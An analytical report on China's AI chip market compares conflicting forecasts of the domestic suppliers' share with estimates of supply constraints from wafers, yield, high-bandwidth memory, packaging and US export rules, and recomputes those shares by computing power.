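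Buyers would then switch at different times. Government bodies, telecom operators and state-owned companies give more weight to a secure domestic supply, so they have reason to switch early. Large cloud companies and model developers compare costs, but they also need mature software and reliable clusters. In Morgan Stanley's optimistic case, Chinese chips spread from inference into some kinds of training, and software improves faster than expected. In its pessimistic case, the products become hard to tell apart and falling prices force suppliers to merge. Some suppliers had already started cutting prices to gain customers. A price war would hurt Chinese suppliers' profits, but it wouldn't necessarily help Nvidia.

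Training and software are the main reasons to expect Nvidia to lose the Chinese market slowly. Morgan Stanley considered Chinese chips roughly two generations behind American ones. The FT中文网 article reported that developers complained Huawei's CANN software was difficult to use, and that this difficulty raised their operating costs. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, worked with Huawei's 950PR chip on its V4 model but did most of the training on Nvidia chips.

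Morgan Stanley has a commercial interest in the industry. In the April report it recommended shares in two Chinese chip designers, Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX, and disclosed that it does business with companies it covers. That interest would tend to make its forecast for Chinese chips more optimistic, so it doesn't easily explain why the bank expected the change to take until 2030.

#### Four versions of the 2030 forecast

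The bank's estimate for 2030 has changed repeatedly. An earlier version gave Chinese suppliers 76% of a $51 billion market, up from 33% in 2024, according to the website index.vn. The April report raised this to 86% of $67 billion. By about 1 July the estimate was 70% of $91 billion, according to 杨's *大摩重磅报告：GPU与XPU，谁将胜出？* ("Major Morgan Stanley report: GPUs or XPUs, which will win?").

In July, Morgan Stanley expected Chinese companies to sell more than it had previously forecast, but it had raised its forecast of total demand even further. Multiplying the Chinese share in each forecast by the size of the market gives Chinese sales in 2030 of about $39 billion in the first version, $58 billion in April and $64 billion in July.

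On 8 October Morgan Stanley changed its estimate again, putting China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 35% in 2025, 45% in 2026, 68% in 2027, 77% in 2028 and 95% in 2030, Eastmoney reported. The bank expects 2027 to be the turning point because China should then have more advanced manufacturing capacity and a better supply of domestic HBM. It forecasts shipments of 4.8 million Chinese accelerators that year, more than IDC counted for the entire market in 2025. Central China Securities also expects new capacity and new products to improve supply in 2027, according to 金融界.

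Morgan Stanley's 45% self-sufficiency rate for 2026 is difficult to reconcile with IDC's 64% for the first half of the year. Press accounts don't define the rate. If it is a share of cards, foreign suppliers would need a large recovery in the second half. It may instead measure money or computing power, either of which would probably give Chinese companies a smaller share than a count of cards, because Nvidia's cards tend to be more expensive and more powerful.

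### The forecasts compared

The forecasts below use different measures, so the shares aren't directly comparable.

| Forecaster | Published | Target year | Measure | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Bernstein | December 2025 | 2026 | AI chip market | about 80% |
| TrendForce | December 2025 | 2026 | High-end AI chips, probably without internet companies' own designs | about 50% |
| TrendForce | June 2026 | 2026 | AI server market | 79% |
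| TrendForce | August 2026 | 2026 | High-end AI chips | nearly 90% |
| Morgan Stanley | October 2026 | 2026 | Self-sufficiency in AI chips | 45% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | July 2026 | to mid-2027 | Accelerator budgets, 60 executives | 46% |
| Morgan Stanley | October 2026 | 2027 | Self-sufficiency in AI chips | 68% |
| Morgan Stanley | October 2026 | 2028 | Self-sufficiency in AI chips | 77% |
| Bernstein | undated | 2028 | Sales | 93% |
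| Morgan Stanley | before April 2026 | 2030 | AI GPU market of $51 billion | 76% |
| Morgan Stanley | April 2026 | 2030 | AI chip market of $67 billion | 86% |
| Morgan Stanley | July 2026 | 2030 | AI GPU market of $91 billion | about 70% |
| Morgan Stanley | October 2026 | 2030 | Self-sufficiency in AI chips | 95% |

Forecasts of domestic chips' share in 2026 range from 45% to nearly 90%. Morgan Stanley published the lowest in October, two months after TrendForce published the highest, so it had more of the year's evidence. On Morgan Stanley's figures, domestic chips would pass 90% in 2029 or 2030. That date is very uncertain, because the bank had raised its 2030 forecast by 25 percentage points in about three months.

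中金在线's *AI芯片行业：国产化率升至逾60%推理成需求主引擎* (2026) ("AI chip industry: domestic share passes 60% as inference becomes the main source of demand") reports an even slower forecast for general-purpose GPUs alone, without naming the forecaster. Chinese companies would have 9.6% of that category in 2026 and 31% in 2029. But IDC counted 991,000 GPUs shipped in the first half of 2026, including 678,000 from Nvidia and roughly 40,000 from AMD, which leaves about 270,000 Chinese ones, or 27%. The 9.6% may measure money or use a narrower definition of a GPU, but it's a poor guide to how many cards Chinese companies are selling.

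## The case that the share is high because chips are scarce

A domestic share of 90% could mean either that Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's or that Nvidia's have gone and too few Chinese chips have taken their place. If chips are scarce, buyers have to wait, pay more or settle for what is available. Tom's Hardware, reporting TrendForce's forecast in August, said the "big question" was whether Chinese suppliers could ship enough to meet demand.

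### How a share can double without extra output

Suppose a country's buyers want 120 accelerators a year. In the first year, domestic companies deliver 40 and foreign companies 60. In the second year, trade barriers cut foreign deliveries to 10, and domestic companies deliver 40 again.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Domestic deliveries | 40 | 40 |
| Foreign deliveries | 60 | 10 |
| Domestic share | 40% | 80% |
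| Unfilled orders | 20 | 70 |

The domestic share doubles even though domestic companies make no more chips than before. Market share includes only completed sales, so the 70 unfilled orders don't affect it.

China's actual chip output is growing, so the example exaggerates. TrendForce's figures imply that for every 66 Chinese and 34 foreign chips China bought in 2025, it will buy 121 Chinese and 13 foreign ones in 2026. The domestic share would rise from 66% to 78% if only Chinese sales changed, and to 84% if only foreign sales changed.

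IDC's card counts give a similar result. In 2025, Chinese companies shipped an average of about 825,000 cards per half-year, and foreign companies shipped 1.18 million. In the first half of 2026, Chinese companies shipped about 1.29 million and foreign companies 720,000. Chinese growth alone would have raised the domestic share from 41% to 52%, and the foreign decline alone would have raised it to 53%. The total stayed at about 2 million cards per half-year. A shortage would keep the total flat during an AI boom, but weak demand could too, so the case for scarcity depends on evidence about production and prices.

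### Wafer capacity

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called this estimate conservative. Huawei's Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. On these figures, SMIC has enough capacity to make them as well as phone processors and other companies' chips.

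Huawei was also expanding its own factories. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, which drew on the same analysis, said these plants could rival or surpass SMIC's capacity in 2026. There is little public sign that they have, and in August 2026 *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7-nanometre-class foundry.

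James reported that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue passed $3 billion for the first time, and that it told customers to expect "fairer pricing", meaning higher prices. Revenue rose to $3.19 billion in the third quarter, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that AI-related demand had grown faster than expected, but his examples were power-management, specialty memory and controller chips. These go into AI servers alongside accelerators, and SMIC mostly makes them on older processes. The company's results are therefore weak evidence of how many accelerators it produces.

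In a July DIGITIMES commentary, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) considered SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than the quality of Chinese chip designs. That seems to contradict SemiAnalysis, but the two may be describing different companies. Huawei is SMIC's most important customer for advanced chips and has helped it develop its manufacturing processes. The other designers share the remaining capacity, so wafer supply may well be their main constraint.

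### Yield

Capacity figures count wafers, so they include defective chips. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reported that Cambricon's yield, the share of its chips that met their specifications, was about 20%. TSMC's yield had passed 60% in test runs of its much newer 2-nanometre process. Cambricon may be able to switch off the faulty parts of some failed chips and sell them as slower products.

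Large chips suffer more from defects than small ones. In the simplest model, which assumes that defects fall at random across the wafer, the yield is:

yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × chip area)

A yield of 20% on an accelerator chip of 6.5 square centimetres implies about 0.25 defects per square centimetre. A phone processor of 1 square centimetre from the same production line would have a yield of about 78%, so a process that works well enough for phones can still waste most of the accelerator chips it makes.

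Small improvements in the process can also raise output a lot. If 80 large chips fit on a wafer, a yield of 20% gives 16 working chips and a yield of 40% gives 32, so this increase in yield would add as much output as building a second factory. SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, reported that Huawei had increased production since mid-2025 by working with SMIC on its 7-nanometre yields. Neither company publishes these yields, so analysts have to guess them, which is largely why estimates of Chinese output differ.

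### High-bandwidth memory

The memory shortage is better documented. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the factor limiting Huawei's chip output in the near term.

Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in preparation for the American restrictions. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that they accumulated about 11.4 million stacks from Samsung. SemiAnalysis put the total from all suppliers at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators at eight stacks each.

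That stockpile was probably running low by the middle of 2026. IDC counted about 2.9 million Chinese cards between January 2025 and June 2026, so 13 million stacks would have provided between four and five per card. Some cheaper cards use no HBM, which would have made the stockpile last longer, but Chinese companies had also used part of it before 2025.

The United States tightened its controls on exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024. Chinese companies have increasingly bought HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

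The main Chinese alternative is CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary computer memory. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported at the end of August that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, which accounted for most of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called this risk production, in which a company makes chips before fully proving the process, and said mass production could follow in 2027.

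Reuters gave more detail on 28 October, citing two unnamed people. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. CXMT would therefore have to make between 2.3 and 3.5 times as much memory as SK Hynix to get the same usable amount. One of the people said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3, and would probably cost more than foreign equivalents.

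CXMT started selling its memory even though it has to discard or rework most of what it makes. Sources told Reuters that it did so because Chinese accelerator companies couldn't get enough memory to increase their output. A company with normal alternatives would be unlikely to start selling a product in that state. CXMT's production started too late in the year to add many finished accelerators in 2026.

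Huawei's HBM supply is harder to assess. The company was shipping its own HBM by November without saying who made it, and no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei could be relying on a small undisclosed producer, or on foreign memory chips stacked by a Chinese company. If its source is larger than outsiders think, most estimates of Huawei's output are too low.

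Designers can also use memory slower than HBM, as Epoch AI assumes some will. TrendForce's "high-end" category probably leaves out cards without HBM, so an HBM shortage can reduce high-end output without reducing IDC's count of all cards.

### Packaging

Huawei's 910C combines two processor chips, called dies, in one package, and a packaging failure can waste working dies. SemiWiki reported that combining the dies had proved difficult and had contributed to shortages.

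A package with two dies and eight HBM stacks has ten parts to attach. If each attachment succeeds 99% of the time, about 90% of packages work, but at 97% the share falls to 74%. One bad attachment can ruin two working dies and eight scarce memory stacks, so packaging losses make the other shortages worse.

Chinese companies offer alternatives to TSMC's CoWoS packaging, but there are no comparable public figures for their capacity, so packaging is the least certain part of any production estimate.

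### From wafers to finished accelerators

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many accelerators SMIC's wafers could yield in 2026. The calculation makes six assumptions:

- SMIC's advanced capacity rises steadily from 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, which gives 630,000 wafers over the year.
- A third of them go to AI accelerators, and the rest to phone processors and other chips.
- Each die measures about 6.5 square centimetres, so about 80 fit on a wafer.
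- The yield is 20% in the low case, as reported for Cambricon, and 40% in the high case.
- Each accelerator uses two dies, like the 910C.
- Packaging succeeds 90% of the time.

| Step | Yield of 20% | Yield of 40% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wafers for accelerators | 210,000 | 210,000 |
| Dies, including defective ones | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| Working dies | 3.4 million | 6.7 million |
| Packages at two dies each | 1.7 million | 3.4 million |
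| **Finished accelerators** | **1.5 million** | **3.0 million** |
| HBM stacks for the finished accelerators, at eight each | 12 million | 24 million |

The result changes in proportion to each assumption. If SMIC gave a sixth of its advanced wafers to accelerators instead of a third, output would halve. If every accelerator used one die, output would double.

3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives a more optimistic estimate of more than 5 million accelerators, assuming that Huawei gets half of SMIC's advanced output and that the yield is below 50%. The steps above give about the same number if accelerators take half of the wafers and the yield is 45%. But 5 million accelerators would need about 40 million HBM stacks, three times the foreign stockpile.

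Even the low case would use nearly as many memory stacks as China had stockpiled in total, and Chinese companies had already used many of those by the start of 2026. If SemiAnalysis's capacity figures are roughly right, memory limits Chinese output more than wafers do.

Cambricon's results also suggest that wafers are not the only constraint on supply. Its reported target of 500,000 chips for the year would take about 31,000 wafers, or 5% of SMIC's advanced capacity, assuming a 20% yield and one die per chip. Yet by IDC's figures, it shipped only about 100,000 cards in the first half. Either SMIC has much less spare capacity than SemiAnalysis estimated, or Cambricon lacked memory or something else it needed.

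### Output compared with demand

DIGITIMES's April forecast of 2.123 million Chinese high-end accelerators in 2026 lies between the two cases above and would correspond to a yield of about 28%. DIGITIMES expected this output to give Chinese suppliers only about 13% of the world market because of low yields, unstable HBM supply and the dominance of Nvidia's CUDA software.

If the 13% is a share of units, the world total would be about 16.3 million accelerators. If Chinese companies sell almost all of their 2.123 million accelerators at home and hold 90% of the high-end market there, as TrendForce forecasts, China will buy about 2.4 million in 2026, or a seventh of the world total. That looks low for a country with several of the world's leading AI developers and some of its largest internet companies.

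The gap in computing power is wider than the gap in the number of chips because Chinese chips are weaker on average. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory.

In June, two months before its 90% forecast, TrendForce reported that the gap between computing demand and supply in China was widening. It attributed the demand to heavy investment by internet companies and to Eastern Data Western Compute, a state programme that builds data centres in China's western provinces to serve the richer east.

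Spending plans, including those for the national data-centre grid, suggest that demand is large. ByteDance reportedly ordered 200,000 Cambricon chips in advance, twice as many as Cambricon shipped to all its customers in the first half of 2026. But planned spending can overstate real demand, because buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need.

Prices are better evidence because buyers pay them. Reuters reported in September that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised the prices of their current and next-generation chips by 20% to 50%. The increases partly reflect the cost of memory, so they don't directly measure the shortage of accelerators. But suppliers could pass on increases that large only if customers had few alternatives. In April, Morgan Stanley found some Chinese suppliers cutting prices to win customers, so the market appears to have tightened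 during the year.

All this supports the view that Chinese buyers can't get as many accelerators as they want, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall is. Measuring it precisely would require an estimate of what they would buy at a given price if Nvidia's best chips were freely available, and none of these forecasters has published one.

### The November rule on foreign foundries

Some Chinese designers avoided the queue at SMIC by using factories abroad. American rules had barred TSMC from making the most powerful Chinese designs, but The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre technology until November 2026. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November closed most of this route.

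The rule changed a system that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had set up in January 2025. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that any advanced logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a controlled data-centre chip, which needs a licence for export to China. The presumption was meant to stop designers from describing a powerful AI chip as something harmless and having a foreign foundry make it.

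A foundry could overcome the presumption in three ways. If BIS had approved or authorised the designer, the foundry could accept the designer's own statement that the chip fell below the control limits, as JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* explains. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company could package the chip outside China and confirm that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's H200 has about 80 billion, so this limit excluded the largest accelerators but could allow smaller ones.

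The November rule narrows the last two routes. Law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that the restriction depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent company is headquartered. For affected Chinese customers, TSMC can no longer use a chip's technical characteristics to show that it is harmless. The Straits Times reported that TSMC has to treat the chip as controlled and obtain a licence unless an exception applies.

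Approved status offers little help. The approved list includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek, but no mainland Chinese company. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the application deadline for designers to the end of the year.

The foundry provision attracted less attention than the rule's controls on renting chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), doesn't mention foundries.

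TSMC immediately ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nanometres and below unless customers obtained licences. Two people told Reuters that TSMC would generally limit Chinese designers to its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. Most leading AI chips need processes of 7 nanometres or smaller. TSMC also told staff to examine customers' parent companies, shareholders and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in other countries.

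Samsung suspended some shipments too. 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* ("Samsung and TSMC halt some advanced chip shipments to China as US tightens export controls"), cites a Financial Times report that named Baidu's chip unit and ByteDance among Samsung's Chinese customers. The suspension covered only part of what Samsung makes for them, and its size is unknown.

These chips count as domestic because Chinese companies design them, so the rule can reduce the supply of domestic accelerators without affecting any Chinese factory. It probably had little effect on the 2026 total, because it came six weeks before the end of the year, when most of the year's chips had already left the foundries. It should have a greater effect in 2027, especially on internet companies that had planned to have their own chips made abroad.

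The rule could also put more pressure on SMIC's capacity. The Decoder reported that SMIC could concentrate on AI chips partly because other Chinese companies still had their phone processors made at TSMC. The new presumption also covers those processors. In *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, Morales (2026) warned of disruption to chips for phones, televisions and cars. An industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license consumer phone chips, but delays could still seriously disrupt production. If Washington refused licenses or took too long to grant them, phone companies would have reason to compete with accelerator designers for SMIC's wafers.

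### Whether past estimates were too low

Sceptics of the scarcity argument reply that Chinese capacity is growing quickly and that outsiders have underestimated it before. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that SMIC's advanced capacity will grow by a third in 2026 and by another third in 2027. Morgan Stanley also assumes rapid growth in its forecast of 4.8 million Chinese accelerators in 2027.

The best-known underestimate came from Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, who told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. IDC later counted 812,000 Huawei cards. The two figures are not quite comparable, because IDC included all types of accelerator and many of the cards contained dies that TSMC had made before Huawei lost access to it. But these differences are unlikely to explain a fourfold gap.

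Forecasts from September 2025 were closer. Design & Reuse reported SemiAnalysis's view that Huawei had enough dies for 805,000 units a year, almost exactly what IDC counted. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. The planned total for all Ascend products was as many as 1.6 million dies, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. The 910Cs would use 1.2 million of those dies, and the other 400,000 could go into single-die chips, for a total of about a million accelerators. Huawei's 572,000 cards in the first half put it on course for about 1.14 million in the year, slightly more than planned.

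3DTested cited another forecast, a SemiAnalysis projection that Huawei could build 1.2 million dies in the last quarter of 2025 alone. The cards Huawei shipped in the following six months would have needed at most 1.14 million dies, even at two per card. The projection may have been too high, or Huawei may have had dies it couldn't use yet because it was short of memory.

| Estimate or plan | Later evidence | Result |
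|---|---|---|
| Kessler: Huawei makes at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025 | 812,000 cards | Much too low |
| Design & Reuse: Huawei has dies for 805,000 units a year | 812,000 cards in 2025 | About right |
| IEEE ComSoc: up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, or about 1 million chips | 572,000 cards in six months | Slightly low so far |
| 3DTested: 1.2 million Huawei dies in late 2025 | 572,000 cards in the next six months | Too high, unless dies were waiting for memory |
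| Tom's Hardware: Cambricon aims for 500,000 chips in 2026 | About 100,000 cards in six months | Too high so far |
| The Decoder: Huawei's factories could rival SMIC in 2026 | SMIC still the only 7-nanometre-class foundry in August | Probably too high |

The reply is partly right. Kessler badly underestimated Huawei, but some of the later forecasts were too low and others too high. Those that were too high were mostly about factories and dies rather than finished cards. Past underestimates are therefore a weak reason to expect Chinese companies to beat current forecasts.

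How quickly the shortage eases will probably depend on memory supply. CXMT could raise its yields quickly once it produces at scale, as memory makers often do with a new product. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow by 2030 as Chinese production grows, but it estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its output of computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

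## What is being counted

Market researchers disagree even about 2025, which is already over. IDC puts foreign suppliers' share of the Chinese market that year at 59%, TrendForce puts it at 34%, and Bernstein puts Nvidia's share alone at about 40%. The three firms count different things, which also affects their figures for 2026.

### Four measures of 2025

DIGITIMES adds a fourth measure. It has published no foreign share for 2025, but its growth forecast implies a number of Chinese high-end chips.

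| Firm | Unit | Chips covered | Internet companies' own chips | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Cards | Data-centre accelerators of all kinds | Includes at least T-Head and Kunlunxin | Foreign 59%, of which Nvidia 55% |
| TrendForce | Not stated | AI servers, probably those with high-end chips | Included, at 20% of the market | Foreign 34% |
| Bernstein | Not stated | AI chips | Not stated | Nvidia about 40%, or 54% in another version |
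| DIGITIMES | Accelerators | High-end cloud accelerators | Includes T-Head and Kunlunxin | About 900,000 Chinese accelerators |

IDC's measure is the clearest. It counts units shipped, not computing capacity or revenue, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). But reporters describe the count loosely. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), a version of the Reuters story on IDC's 2025 figures, calls the Chinese suppliers' 41% a share of the "AI accelerator server market", although all its numbers are counts of cards. TrendForce's June figures also refer to an "AI server market", but that phrase alone doesn't show that TrendForce counted servers, and Deng reported the figures without a unit.

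TrendForce's idea of a high-end chip seems to depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* (2026) divides Nvidia's high-end shipments among the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. The H20 is a Hopper chip with HBM, so TrendForce presumably counts it as high-end despite its weak processor. It's less clear whether TrendForce also counts Blackwell cards that use graphics memory, or whether a Chinese chip has to reach some minimum speed to qualify.

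Bernstein's measure is the hardest to identify. Bernstein gave Nvidia and Huawei equal shares for 2025, while IDC counted 2.7 Nvidia cards for every Huawei card. These shares also don't match Bernstein's reported revenue figures for Huawei.

### Why IDC and TrendForce differ

Suppose that IDC and TrendForce were looking at the same cards in 2025 and that TrendForce gave them different weights, for example by counting money. IDC counted 2.36 million foreign cards and 1.65 million Chinese ones. If *w* is the weight of a foreign card relative to a Chinese one, a foreign share of 34% requires:

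2.36*w* ÷ (2.36*w* + 1.65) = 0.34, so *w* = 0.36

TrendForce probably didn't measure the market in money or servers. If it had used money, the average foreign card would have to sell for about a third of the price of a Chinese one, but the H20 cost about as much as Huawei's competing chip. A count of servers would require each foreign server to hold almost three times as many cards as a Chinese one, but Nvidia's and Huawei's standard AI servers both hold eight.

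The treatment of internet companies' own chips doesn't explain the gap either. Excluding T-Head and Kunlunxin would raise IDC's foreign share from 59% to 65%, and excluding the internet companies' chips would raise TrendForce's from 34% to 43%. The two shares would still be 22 points apart.

IDC tracks 11 Chinese suppliers, so it might have missed chips that internet companies make only for themselves. But the foreign share would fall to 34% only if IDC had missed about 2.9 million of these chips, which is more than the 1.65 million Chinese cards it counted in total.

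The remaining possible explanation for the lower foreign share is the narrower category, but it can lower that share only if most of the Nvidia cards in IDC's count were not high-end. Otherwise, leaving out cheap cards would probably remove more Chinese products than American ones and raise the foreign share.

If 900,000 Chinese high-end accelerators made up 66% of the high-end market, as DIGITIMES's figures indicate, that market totaled about 1.36 million accelerators, of which about 460,000 were foreign. Only a fifth of the foreign cards that IDC counted would then have been high-end, and the rest would have to be excluded.

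Nvidia's results make this plausible. The company reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to April 2025, before the US government began requiring licences for the chip, and it sold few in China during the rest of the year. Reuters reported in 2024 that Nvidia was charging Chinese distributors $12,000 to $15,000 for an H20. At those prices, $4.6 billion would have bought 310,000 to 380,000 cards.

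IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about 990,000 cards to China in the second half of 2025, when it was selling hardly any H20s there. Most of those cards must have been other products, probably cheaper ones with graphics memory, though some may have been stronger chips that reached China unofficially.

Average prices fit this explanation too. Dividing Bernstein's $37 billion estimate of the 2025 market by IDC's 4 million cards gives about $9,250 a card. 中金在线's larger figure of 323.6 billion yuan gives roughly $11,000. Both averages are below the reported price of an H20, so IDC's total probably includes many cheap cards.

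The narrower category is therefore the best available explanation, although it combines figures from several firms that may define their terms differently. If it is right, IDC and TrendForce can both be roughly correct about 2025, because Nvidia would have sold most of the accelerators in China but only about a third of the high-end ones.

### The highest possible share on IDC's count

IDC's count for the first half of 2026 sets an upper limit on the domestic share for the full year, because the foreign cards already shipped count toward the year's total. IDC's forecast of 19% growth, reported by both 劉 and Radar Digital, implies a total of about 4.76 million cards.

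A foreign share of 10% would be 476,000 cards, but Nvidia had already shipped 678,000 by the end of June. By this count, the domestic share would be at most about 86%, even if no foreign cards entered China after June.

The real limit is somewhat lower. AMD and other foreign suppliers seem to have shipped about 40,000 cards in the first half, and Nvidia sold about $2.4 billion of chips to China in the autumn. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Nvidia was planning to charge Chinese customers about $27,000 for an H200. If all the autumn sales were H200s at that price, Nvidia sold about 89,000 cards.

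| Foreign cards included | Running total | Highest domestic share in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia, January–June | 678,000 | 86% |
| AMD and others, January–June | 718,000 | 85% |
| Nvidia's autumn sales | 807,000 | 83% |

The price of an H200 makes little difference to the limit. At $20,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 120,000 cards and the limit would be 82%. At $40,000 each, it would buy 60,000 and the limit would be 84%.

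IDC's growth forecast matters more, because the same number of foreign cards would be a smaller share of a larger market. For 807,000 foreign cards to be 10% of the market, the total would have to reach about 8.1 million cards in 2026, twice as many as in 2025. About 6 million of those would have to come in the second half of the year, compared with 2 million in the first.

Chinese suppliers probably won't reach even an 83% share. To do so, they would have to ship about 2.66 million cards in the second half, slightly more than twice their first-half total. Assuming no foreign cards arrive beyond the autumn sales, their share for the year will be 76% if they ship as many cards as in the first half, and 80% if they ship 50% more.

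All of these results are well above some other forecasts made during the year. In July, Goldman Sachs expected domestic chips to exceed half of shipments in 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *中國AI晶片加速自主化 2026年本土方案比重望突破50%* (2026) ("China's AI chips speed up self-reliance, with domestic products likely to pass 50% in 2026"). By IDC's count, the domestic share was 64% in the first six months.

### What TrendForce's forecast would require

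The limit of 83% to 86% doesn't refute TrendForce, whose "nearly 90%" applies only to China's high-end AI chip market.

The two counts can still be checked against each other. If Chinese companies ship the 2.123 million high-end accelerators that DIGITIMES forecast, and these make up 90% of the high-end market, the remaining 10% would be about 236,000 foreign accelerators. If Chinese shipments instead grow by TrendForce's 83% from the same base, to 1.65 million, the remaining 10% would be about 183,000.

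The H200 is certainly high-end, so the autumn sales would use up 38% to 49% of the foreign high-end cards that TrendForce's forecast allows, leaving 94,000 to 147,000 for all other sales this year. The forecast can therefore hold only if at most about 14% to 22% of the 678,000 cards that Nvidia shipped in the first half were high-end.

This is possible, since the comparable figure for 2025 was about 20%. But it leaves TrendForce little margin for error, and checking it would require a product breakdown that IDC has not published, according to 凤凰网. If even a third of Nvidia's first-half cards were H20s, H200s or full-strength Blackwell chips, the domestic share of the high-end market would be nearer 84% to 87% than 90%.

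### Shares by computing power

Weighting each card by its total processing performance (TPP) gives the share of computing power that domestic companies supply:

domestic share of power = *s* × *C* ÷ (*s* × *C* + (1 − *s*) × *F*)

Here *s* is the domestic share of cards, *C* is the TPP of a Chinese card and *F* is the TPP of a foreign one. If the two cards are equally powerful, the domestic share of computing power is the same as the domestic share of cards. The more powerful the foreign card is relative to the Chinese one, the lower the domestic share of computing power.

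Huawei's Ascend 950PR can represent the Chinese cards. Epoch AI reports that it performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000. Nvidia lists the H20 at 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. It lists the B200, a leading Blackwell chip, at 2,250 trillion, for a TPP of 36,000. The H200's TPP is 15,832.

The table applies these figures to a market where Chinese companies supply 64 of every 100 cards, as IDC found for the first half of 2026, and to one where they supply 90. Each row is calculated as if all the foreign cards were the same Nvidia chip.

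| Nvidia chip | TPP | Domestic power, 64 Chinese cards in 100 | Domestic power, 90 Chinese cards in 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H20 | 2,368 | 86% | 97% |
| H200 | 15,832 | 47% | 82% |
| B200 | 36,000 | 28% | 67% |

Chinese companies' share of computing power depends more on which Nvidia chips are sold than on whether Chinese companies supply 64% or 90% of cards. If the Nvidia chips are H20s, IDC's 64% share of cards equals 86% of computing power. If they are H200s, it equals slightly less than half, and if they are B200s, little more than a quarter. If Chinese companies supplied 90% of cards and the other 10% were B200s, Nvidia would still supply a third of China's new computing power.

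Nvidia's shipments in any year include more than one chip model, so the true figure lies between these rows. If most of Nvidia's first-half cards were cheap products that needed no American licence, domestic chips probably had a larger share of processing power than of cards. A fairly small number of powerful Nvidia chips could reverse that. The estimated 89,000 H200s from the autumn have as much processing power as about 176,000 of Huawei's 950PRs, or nearly 600,000 H20s.

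The Chinese side of the calculation is uncertain too. The 950PR is a new Huawei product. Many cards from smaller companies are weaker than it, while Huawei's two-die 910C is probably stronger. If the average Chinese card had a TPP of 4,000 instead of 8,000, the domestic share would fall from 47% to 31% against H200s and from 86% to 75% against H20s.

#### Memory speed

TPP leaves out memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can generate text for users. This makes the H20 look much worse than it is, because its memory can move about 4 terabytes of data a second, while Epoch AI lists 1.6 terabytes a second for the 950PR.

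In a mix of 64 Huawei cards and 36 H20s, Huawei would supply 86% of the processing power but 42% of the memory bandwidth. If the 36 other cards were H200s, which each have 4.8 terabytes a second of bandwidth, Huawei's share of the bandwidth would be 37%.

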